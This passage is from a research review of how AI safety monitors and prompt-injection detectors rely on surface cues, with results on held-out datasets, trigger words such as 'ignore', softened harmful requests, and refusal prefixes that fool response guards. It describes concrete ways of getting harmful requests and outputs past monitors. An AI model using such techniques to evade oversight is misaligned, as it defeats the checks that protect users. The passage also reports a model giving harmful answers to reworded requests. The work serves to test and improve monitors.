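| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 |
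| deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The drop ranges from 1 to 25 points, and a high score on a familiar source does not predict the size of the drop. The two columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little. Results also varied between language models. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks when that dataset was left out, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

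Harmless datasets that are easy to classify make the problem look smaller than it is. When Fomin left out Dolly or OpenOrca, two collections of general instructions and questions, the probe classified 98% to 99.6% of the samples correctly, but it caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the samples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Leaving out one harmless dataset therefore still left copies of some of its samples in the training data, and removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap.

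Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the choice of threshold. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and an operator could not know it in advance. But a better threshold would not always have helped. On BIPIA, the probe's AUC was only 0.655, so it was bad at ranking attacks above harmless texts.

LODO also affects comparisons with released monitors. At Llama Guard's FPR of 3.0%, the probe caught more of the injections hidden in other content than Llama Guard did (60.4% vs. 27.4%) but fewer of the harmful requests (63.9% vs. 97.4%). At Prompt Guard 2's FPR of 0.4%, the probe caught fewer of the hidden injections than Prompt Guard 2 did (20.5% vs. 37.3%). This detailed result contradicts Fomin's summary, which puts the probe ahead of Prompt Guard 2 on hidden injections at a matched FPR.

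Narendra (2026) ran a stricter version of the test in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, holding out one attack source and one harmless source together so that neither class in the test was familiar. Narendra first excluded any source if more than 5% of its prompts shared a 13-word sequence with other sources of the same class, or if more than 5% were close paraphrases. In this test, linear probes on four guard models were on average 16.4 points more accurate than the guard models' own verdicts. Unfamiliar sources make the task harder, but a linear classifier with good features can still beat a released monitor on them.

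Neither version of the test can rule out that the underlying language model saw the data in pretraining. *Gate AI* (2026), a company's benchmark report, calls this almost certain for several public collections, including deepset, SafeGuard and BIPIA, all three of which are in Fomin's benchmark. A word counter has no pretraining, which gives it a small advantage as a baseline.

### What knowing the source is worth

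Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A few words would probably be enough to identify some datasets. Every Mosscap sample contains the same system prompt about guarding the password "LIGHTHOUSE", and every sample from LLMail, a set of email attacks, contains the field names "Subject:" and "Body:".

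Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so knowing a sample's source often reveals its label. Fomin does not calculate how well a classifier would do if it used only the source and always gave that source's more common label, but the published dataset sizes and percentages are enough to work this out.

| Source | Samples | Malicious | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
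| Six malicious datasets | 23,120 | 100% | 23,120 |
| Five harmless datasets | 40,922 | 0% | 40,922 |
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95% | 14,250 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 91% | 2,011 |
| SafeGuard | 8,236 | 30% | 5,765 |
| deepset | 546 | 37% | 344 |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | 3,000 |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **105,034** | **47%** | **about 94,400** |

This classifier would be right about 90% of the time without any information about what an attack is, compared with 53% for calling everything harmless. If it scored each sample by the share of attacks in its source, its AUC would be about 0.97. The real probe did worse on both measures when tested on new datasets, with 81.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.912. An AUC of 0.97 in cross-validation on this benchmark would therefore be no evidence that a monitor can detect attacks.

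The calculation shows how much a classifier could gain from knowing the source, but not whether Fomin's probe used it. The probe must have learned something more, because its cross-validation AUC was 0.996 and it was 94.5% accurate on Jayavibhav when its training data included that dataset, where the source is no help. But much of what it learned did not transfer, since accuracy on Jayavibhav fell to 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. Across five datasets with substantial shares of both classes, the average drop was 12.5 points. Mixing attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset removes the easiest shortcut but leaves others, such as the writing habits of whoever wrote each class.

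### Do shortcuts explain the drop?

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns activations into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each corresponds to one concept. Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features, retrained it with each dataset left out, and gave every feature a retention score:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

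A score near 1 means that a feature's weight does not depend on any one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) scored below 0.5, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 were much more active on attacks than on harmless text, so they would have passed a simple check for relevance. One kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

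A low score does not prove that a feature is an artifact. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts, but it also supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts. A feature that correctly detected such attempts would also lose weight without Mosscap, because few of them would remain in the data.

Removing the 14 features barely changed the result. The average AUC on datasets with both classes fell from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO. The experiment is a weak test of the broader idea, though, because the 14 features all came from the top 50 of the autoencoder's 131,072, and 43% of the top 200 were unstable.

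Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in overall accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight samples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
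| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give attacks and harmless samples equal weight | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the unstable features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to undoing the damage. Training against a second classifier was also unstable, with large gains on some datasets and losses on others. The weak results for balancing agree with *When More is Less* (2023), which examines models trained on data from two hospitals. Giving both hospitals the same share of sick patients often improved performance, but not always.

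Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks. One would expect this if attacks hidden in tool outputs come mostly from one dataset, because their format identifies the dataset but is also part of what such an attack looks like.

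The drop may also occur simply because leaving out a dataset often removes a type of attack from the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when only one of the two datasets was left out at a time, but 44.6% when both were. A monitor can fail on a new kind of attack because nothing in its training data resembled it, even if the monitor learned no misleading clues.

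Akhi's experiments support this explanation for at least one detector. The fine-tuned DeBERTa caught every attack of two familiar types, even though the test used new documents and new wording. It caught only 18.2% of the attacks disguised with encodings such as base64, a type Akhi had kept out of training. ProtectAI's second DeBERTa detector, trained on other data, caught all of them. When Akhi added 24 examples of disguised and split-up attacks to the training set, accuracy on a test of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the old kinds nor a larger model made a comparable difference. However, the 24 examples were built in the same way as the test attacks, so the improvement could come partly from the detector recognising how Akhi builds them.

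## Do safety classifiers learn intent or surface cues?

Developers often want a safety monitor to recognise harmful intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes a guard model trained to detect unsafe intent, not just unsafe-looking vocabulary. But "intent" can mean the writer's purpose, the meaning of the request, or the likely harm, and a classifier can be good at judging one and bad at another.

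### Purpose, meaning and likely harm

The writer's purpose is what they want to do with the answer. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a drug's lethal dose in exactly the same words, and no classifier that reads only the question can tell them apart. At best, it can estimate how often people who ask such a question mean harm. A monitor can still do well if people with bad purposes tend to write differently, as spammers do. To test whether it detects purpose itself, a researcher needs texts whose writers' purposes are known from another source and are not obvious from the topic.

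The meaning of a request is what it asks for, and most of that is in the text. A monitor that tracks meaning should change its verdict when a request becomes harmless but keeps its alarming words, and should keep its verdict when only the wording changes. A monitor that reacts to surface cues will tend to do the opposite.

How likely a request is to cause harm also depends on the model that receives it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven fairly small open models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Guard models fine-tuned to predict a harmful outcome reached an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.885 with access to the response, but only 0.05 to 0.51 with the prompt alone. A monitor can therefore classify a request correctly and still predict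 poorly whether harm will result.

### Harmless text with alarming words

XSTest (2024), which Tsatsos used to test probes, contains 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that share many alarming words. A monitor that flagged all 450 would have an F1 of 0.62. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.95 for WildGuard, 0.91 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 0.88 for Llama Guard 3. These guards evidently do more than react to alarming words, at least on prompts like those in XSTest.

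However, the XSTest prompts have been public for years, so the guards' developers may have trained on them or on something similar. Doing well on XSTest also doesn't guarantee doing well on similar prompts. WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest of the 13 guards tested, but it flagged 23% of PHTest, another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Qwen3Guard flagged 20% and Llama Guard 3 only 5%.

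NotInject, a dataset from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), tests prompt injection detectors for the same weakness. To build it, Li and Liu compared word frequencies in injections and ordinary prompts, and picked out words that ranked much higher in the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers then removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113 trigger words such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless texts that each contained one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked the texts by hand.

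Four open detectors, all small neural networks, each flagged more than 40% of the NotInject texts. One of them, from ProtectAI, classified a question about ignoring a warning in code as an injection. It gave the word "ignore" an extremely high attention weight, although attention weights are only weak evidence of what caused a classification.

Li and Liu tested their own detector more directly by giving it every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, then added these texts to the training data and retrained the detector. They named the retrained detector InjecGuard and later renamed it PIGuard. Its accuracy averaged more than 83% across attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject.

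GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and PIGuard's extra training texts, apparently from the same instructions, so some of PIGuard's success on NotInject may come from recognising that model's style. PIGuard flagged many harmless tool outputs in Liu's test, which fits this explanation.

### Low false-positive rates on NotInject

Newer guard models flag few or none of the NotInject texts. The table gives the counts Lek and colleagues reported in September 2026, next to each guard's average F1 on six collections of harmful and harmless content. Ranges cover different sizes of the same guard.

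| Guard | NotInject texts flagged (of 339) | Average F1 on harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0.85 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| NemoGuard | 2 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 5 | 0.80–0.83 |
| WildGuard | 5 | 0.85 |
| Granite Guardian | 20 | 0.70–0.82 |

Most guards predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, instead hides some of the words in a text, predicts them once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, and chooses the label that gives the better predictions. Every word can then affect the verdict, which should make it harder for one alarming word to dominate. This method raised F1 by about four points over asking the same network for a label directly. But the NotInject comparison leaves out the direct version, so we can't tell whether the method explains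 the absence of false positives.

The table is weak evidence about injection detection because these guards mainly detect harmful content. A guard that doesn't check for injections is unlikely to react to the word "ignore". Lek and colleagues don't report recall on injection attacks, but other tests suggest it may be low. Li and Liu found that Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject but missed too many attacks. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 caught 43.7% of injections and flagged 45.9% of harmless texts, which is no better than guessing.

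Even fixed rules can produce few false positives on NotInject. A baseline in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which appears to consist of text patterns, flagged only three of the 339 harmless texts. False positives therefore need to be reported alongside recall for the same detector at the same threshold. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a DeBERTa detector screening papers and résumés flagged no harmless documents but missed every attack, while a DistilBERT detector caught every attack but flagged every harmless document.

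*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) attributes its detector's false positives on NotInject to mistaking text about instructions or security for actual attacks. Shire and Kim hypothesize a similar explanation for the false positives in PIDS-Bench.

### The same request in softer words

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests. Other language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the share of all 647 requests that each monitor flagged.

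| Monitor | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe on Gemma 4 | 43% | 79% | 94% |

Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Gpt-oss-safeguard, a large model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, had the flag rate that varied least, but it missed more of the blunt requests than the other monitors did.

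Gemma 4, the monitored model, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the softer, indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 55%.

A lower score for an indirect request may well be reasonable as an estimate of the writer's purpose, since the request is arguably more ambiguous, but it is a poor estimate of harm. Two automatic graders agreed that Gemma had given at least one harmful answer to 86% of the requests that it refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softened.

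To test whether bluntness itself affects the verdict, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's activations change, on average, between the indirect and blunt versions of a request. Adding this change to the activations for other indirect requests, without altering their text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A change measured on harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So Qwen3Guard seems to treat blunt phrasing as a sign of harm, even when the phrasing adds no information about the request. The experiment covers one guard and one kind of intervention, and bluntness is not purely lexical, so the results do not show that the guard works like a word counter.

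### Refusals as proof of safety

Some guards also judge a model's responses, and a refusal in the response can mislead them. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two widely used training sets. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix were labeled harmless, and only 114 of 19,750 refusals in GR-Train were labeled harmful. Developers often get their harmless responses from models that refuse harmful requests and their harmful responses from models without safety training. The training data therefore contains almost no responses that refuse and then provide harmful content anyway.

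Feng and colleagues added short refusals to harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. The table covers three refusals, each placed at the start of 282 harmful responses, and shows how many responses changed from "harmful" to "harmless" with at least one of them. For comparison, the last column gives the same figure for three sentences that are not refusals.

| Guard | Training data | Caught before the change | Lost after a refusal | Lost after another sentence |
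|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 harmful responses, so WildGuard stopped catching more than half of those it had originally caught. On another test set, with the refusal at the end, it stopped catching 59.4% of all harmful responses.

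Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, were also affected. With the refusal at the start, their eight-billion-parameter versions lost about 6%, close to what the other guards lost with an unrelated sentence. But the larger Llama Guard 3 lost 23.9% on the other test set when the refusal came at the end. Smaller versions of a guard were usually more vulnerable than larger ones.

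The two guards trained on Aegis2 data hardly reacted to refusals. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject, so a guard trained on it cannot rely on refusals alone to recognise a safe response. This plausibly explains the result, but the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain one guard on both kinds of data.

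Keywords do not fully explain the effect. A fragment that no longer expressed a refusal changed none of WildGuard's verdicts, and the more complete the refusal, the more verdicts it changed. The guard apparently detected the refusal but gave it too much weight. A shortcut can therefore depend on a phrase's meaning, much as some of the lie detectors described earlier responded to whether an answer followed instructions.

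Feng and colleagues switched off the small set of attention heads and neurons in each network that they identified as responsible for the mistaken verdicts. Across seven guards, the average loss when a refusal was added to the start of a response fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on unaltered responses barely changed. The guards still recognised genuine refusals, so their reliance on the shortcut was at least partly separate from that ability.

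### How training changes the cue

Karne's training experiments provide a controlled comparison, which is missing for the refusal shortcut. Karne fine-tuned one guard, Qwen3Guard, on different data and reset its threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The second column of the table shows what share of 105 new indirect requests the guard caught, all of which Gemma had answered. The last column shows the guard's average recall on 24 outside collections of harmful prompts.

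| Fine-tuning data | Indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Outside recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
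| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

When the only indirectly worded requests in the training data were harmful, the guard began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless indirect requests mostly corrected this. OR-Bench's harmless prompts had the opposite effect because they are mostly indirect and concern sensitive topics. Without harmful indirect examples to balance them, the guard learned to treat such requests as harmless and caught almost none of the harmful ones that Gemma answered.

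Fine-tuning on harmful requests also made the guard more likely to flag harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Another version was also trained on harmless requests with such words, in all three wordings, and penalised for changing the guard's original scores on harmless text. This reduced the share of XSTest prompts flagged to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive attacks fell by 13 points. No version was best on every test, so the results don't show that any of them learned the meaning of a request independently of its wording. All the versions used the same network, so other neural guards may not rely on the same surface cues.

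*HaloGuard 1.0* applies a similar idea on a larger scale. Its developers divided harmful requests into many narrow categories and generated a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a legitimate aim. The smaller of the two models (0.8 billion parameters) had an average F1 of 0.909 and a false-positive rate of 4.3% on seven benchmarks, ahead of guards up to 30 times its size. None of those benchmarks consists of matched pairs, so the scores do not show whether training on the pairs made the model rely less on vocabulary.

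### General models and specialised filters

If recognising harm requires understanding a request, a capable general-purpose model should be good at it without special training. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this in early 2025 with a benchmark called BELLS. It has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised using jailbreaks. They asked general models to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless and compared their results with those of specialised filters. The table gives the percentage of direct harmful prompts caught in four of the eleven categories.

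| System | Malware and hacking | Physical harm | Weapons of mass destruction | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 97 | 100 | 20 |
| NeMo (uses GPT-3.5) | 93 | 97 | 100 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80 | 79 | 70 | 47 |
| Lakera Guard | 90 | 79 | 63 | 43 |
| Prompt Guard | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prompt Guard and LLM Guard did much better on jailbreaks, catching about 55% and 80%. The paper's summary table lists these as the rates for direct prompts, but its two detection columns appear to have been swapped, since they don't match the results by category. According to the researchers' forum post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, specialised filters flagged even a question about how to make hot chocolate when it was in a jailbreak template.

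These filters evidently responded to the form of a prompt rather than to what it asked for. The comparison is a little unfair, because Prompt Guard and LLM Guard are meant to detect jailbreaks and injections. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to handle every kind of misuse. The general models' lead over Llama Guard 4 is stronger evidence for them, because Llama Guard 4 is designed to recognise harmful content. The expert advice category is an exception, perhaps because people disagree about which requests for advice are harmful.

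More recent results are less one-sided. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including general models from late 2025 and early 2026. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful direct requests and flagged no harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. However, Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline prompts, so vocabulary alone may be enough to separate most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones. They did not test a word counter, and the similar scores do not show that either kind of system understands what people are asking.

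Their jailbreak test is more informative because it puts harmful and harmless requests into the same disguises. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. General models also had higher median detection on three of the four jailbreak collections. A detector that blocks every jailbreak template is not distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, though an operator might be happy with that because ordinary users rarely write such templates.

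Greater capability seemed mainly to reduce false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the disguised harmless requests and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6%, while both caught about 77% of the harmful ones. General models still had trouble with requests they could not easily read. The median model caught only 10% of requests whose letters were drawn with other characters.

On prompt injection, PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models were at a disadvantage because Waibl and colleagues asked them to look for harm, not injections. An instruction hidden in a document can be an attack even if it seems harmless.

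General-purpose models can also pick up surface cues. A small Mistral model caught 97% of the harmful content in BELLS-O, some of which another Mistral model had written. After a different model paraphrased the synthetic texts, the small model caught 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. The small model had apparently been relying on cues in the other Mistral model's writing style.

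The evidence for surface cues is strongest for small injection detectors and for guards whose training data tied a style to one label. Capable general models seem more likely to judge meaning, given their results on disguised requests and on HateCheck's difficult cases. Guards such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard fall in between. They separate most of the matched prompts in XSTest, but blunt wording easily affects them, and refusals easily affect WildGuard too. Few of these studies include a word-counting model, so they show that neural monitors can depend on surface cues, but not that counting words would work as well.

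### When the purpose is not in the text

Sometimes a monitor does not receive enough text to judge. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes some of its guard model's misses to prompts that are harmless in isolation but harmful as part of a longer conversation. Someone can also divide a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. In *AgentHazard* (2026), no guard flagged more than 5% of such tasks after reading only the first step. With all the steps, the best guard, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27%.

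More context helped, but the guards missed most of the harmful tasks even with the full description. Size made little difference, since Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all flagged between 15% and 17%. The researchers suspect that the guards' training data lacked tasks of this kind.

A monitor can also compare a suspicious instruction with what the user asked for. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, a detector that could do this caught 99.4% of injections, while ProtectAI's detector, which read only the suspicious text, caught 88.8%. But the context-aware model caught only 11.6% before it was fine-tuned for the task, so access to the context was not enough by itself.

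In other cases, even the complete text may reveal nothing about the writer's purpose. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected written arguments in German and English. They asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. Because people who disagree can argue for the same statement, neither the topic nor the facts reveal who is being deceptive. In two of the three datasets, participants reported their belief both before and after writing, in case writing the argument had changed it.

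The researchers tested logistic regression and three other classifiers on features such as pronouns, emotional words and sentence length. They also fine-tuned encoders and prompted several language models. On an older deception dataset, the feature-based classifiers and encoders reached F1 scores of about 0.7 to 0.8. On the new datasets, every type of model performed close to chance. With better prompts, the language models usually scored no higher than 0.53 to 0.57 on the new data. One prompt produced a score of 0.73, but only because the model labeled everything deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, were not substantially better.

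None of the linguistic cues that earlier research had linked to deception correlated significantly with it in the new data, and the cues that worked on older datasets differed from one dataset to another. When a language model gave a wrong verdict, its explanation was often that the text was factually correct or expressed a personal opinion, neither of which shows that the writer was sincere.

These writers had little to lose by lying, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result does not prove that written deception never leaves a trace. It is also weak evidence of whether a guard can understand a harmful request, because someone who wants help with a crime usually has to describe the help they need, whereas an insincere argument can be identical to a sincere one. As with the identical denials in EleutherAI's experiment, a monitor that screens human writers would need information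 from outside the text, such as what the same person asked for earlier.

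## How can a benchmark be built that word counts cannot pass?

Word counts failed the deception test of Velutharambath and colleagues, but so did every other model they tried. A useful benchmark has to defeat word counts and still leave enough information in the text for a careful reader to answer correctly. Some experiments described earlier come closer by using harder test data. They hold out a whole dataset for testing, test on later material, or exclude texts that contain the most telling words. Researchers can also check a benchmark against a simple baseline, make the two classes resemble each other, or change how they train the deep model.

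### A word-count baseline as the floor

The easiest safeguard is to train a word counter on the same data as the deep model and publish both scores. Suppose the word counter has an AUC of 0.95 and the deep model 0.98. Chance is 0.50, so the word counter achieves 0.45 of the deep model's 0.48 above chance, or about 94%, without using word order or context. The remaining 0.03 may still matter to an operator, because the deep model ranks only 2% of the pairs of harmful and harmless texts the wrong way round, compared with 5% for the word counter, a 60% reduction in these mistakes.

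A small gap doesn't prove that the deep model relies on words alone, since a model that understood every text would score about the same. A model can also fail to use a shortcut that is available. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. On HaluEval, a popular test set, a simple measure of word overlap between answers had an AUC of 0.98, but 15 of the 22 detectors scored below 0.60. The paper treats a detector that scores within 0.05 of the overlap measure as relying on the same differences in wording, but a gap that small is only a good reason to suspect it.

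Better evidence comes from scoring the deep model separately on the texts that the word counter gets wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI. A low baseline score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of superficial cues. The classes may still differ in formatting or word order, which a bag of words mostly misses. The baseline may also be poorly tuned, since researchers have little incentive to improve one they hope will fail.

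### Edited pairs

Pairing each harmful text with an almost identical harmless one removes most accidental differences between the classes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while changing as little as possible. They trained two models, an SVM with TF-IDF features and BERT, on the original reviews, the edited reviews or both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

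| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The edited reviews were hard for the word counter only when it had not trained on any. After training only on original reviews, it scored at chance on the edited ones, while BERT lost five points. After training on edited reviews, the word counter scored 91.2% on them, slightly above BERT and well above its own 80.0% on original reviews. Editing had made the reviews easier to classify by word counts, probably because the workers tended to make the same word changes. To make a review positive, for example, they often removed "bad" and "worst" and inserted "great" and "best".

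A linear classifier scores a text by adding up the weights of its words, so replacing one word with another changes the score by the difference between their weights. The classifier gets both texts right if the word in the harmful text has the higher weight and the threshold falls between the two scores. A word counter that learns suitable weights for "person" and "process" can therefore separate "How can I kill a person?" from "How can I kill a process?" Such pairs defeat it only if the swapped words were absent from its training data, or if the same words mark the harmful text in some pairs and the harmless text in others.

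*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses edited examples only for testing, partly to avoid giving models new shortcuts to learn. A contrast set is a test example plus a few slightly altered versions, most of which have a different correct answer. Experts, usually the dataset's creators, write the alterations without checking them against a model. Writing the alterations took one to three minutes per example for most of the ten datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand examples.

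A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. This is much stricter than accuracy, since a monitor that gives both members of a pair the same verdict is right half the time but never consistent. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the altered versions, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, a specialised model's F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it was consistent on only 39.0% of the sets. People's scores on four of the datasets fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the altered examples were not just harder for everyone.

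Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. Nobody can write every possible variation of an example, and people tend to think of the same few variations.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses another risk of training on edited examples. Several features of a text may be real evidence for its label, but editors may change only one of them. The others then appear equally often with both labels, so a model learns to ignore them along with the accidental features. For example, if every harmless version of an attack changed only the target, a monitor might learn to rely on the target and little else.

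### Labels that depend on a combination

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit SNLI, and this time the edits defeated the simple baseline. The workers changed the first sentence of a pair and kept the second, so the same second sentence appeared with different labels. A network trained on only the second sentences of the edited pairs was right 34.2% of the time on the edited test set, about the same as always choosing the most common label (34.6%). Training on more pairs of this kind would not have helped, because the network needed information from the first sentence.

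A similar design can defeat a word counter that reads everything. Suppose one user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in an email, and another asks it to delete the files that an email lists. One email contains an instruction to transfer money and the other an instruction to delete files. Each instruction is harmless if it matches the user's request and an attack if it doesn't, which gives four combinations. With plain word counts, a linear classifier's score is the sum of a part for the request and a part for the email. The two harmless combinations contain the same requests and emails as the two attacks, so their scores have the same total:

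(r₁ + e₁) + (r₂ + e₂) = (r₁ + e₂) + (r₂ + e₁)

A linear classifier on word counts therefore cannot score both attacks above a threshold and both harmless combinations below it, whatever weights it learns. A nonlinear model on word counts could memorise these four combinations, so the test should also use requests and instructions that are absent from training. This design suits prompt injection, where the user's request partly determines what counts as an attack. It is less useful for requests that are harmful in any context.

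### Attacks and harmless prompts in the same context

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, built a benchmark in which attacks and harmless prompts share an application's ordinary vocabulary. Each attack begins with a normal request, such as a question for an assistant that discusses films. A linking phrase then steers the model away from that request, and a malicious instruction follows. GPT-4o rewrote the linking phrases to avoid well-known trigger words. The harmless prompts have the same structure, but their linking phrases contain trigger words from NotInject and their final instructions are safe. A monitor that looks for trigger words will therefore tend to pass the attacks and flag the harmless prompts.

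The table gives results for two of the six applications. CaptureGuard is Kholkar and Ahuja's own detector, a DeBERTa model they trained on prompts from the same process and on public data.

| Detector | Attacks missed, films | Harmless flagged, films | Attacks missed, Python | Harmless flagged, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 23% | 43% | 31% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 100% | 99% | 36% | 1% |
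| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 7% | 9% | 14% | 3% |
| CaptureGuard | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

PIGuard got almost every film prompt wrong, as you would expect from a detector that relied entirely on trigger words. But the reversal is so complete, and so different from the Python result, that its outputs may have been matched to the wrong labels. GPT-4o did well, but it had helped write the prompts and may have recognised its own style.

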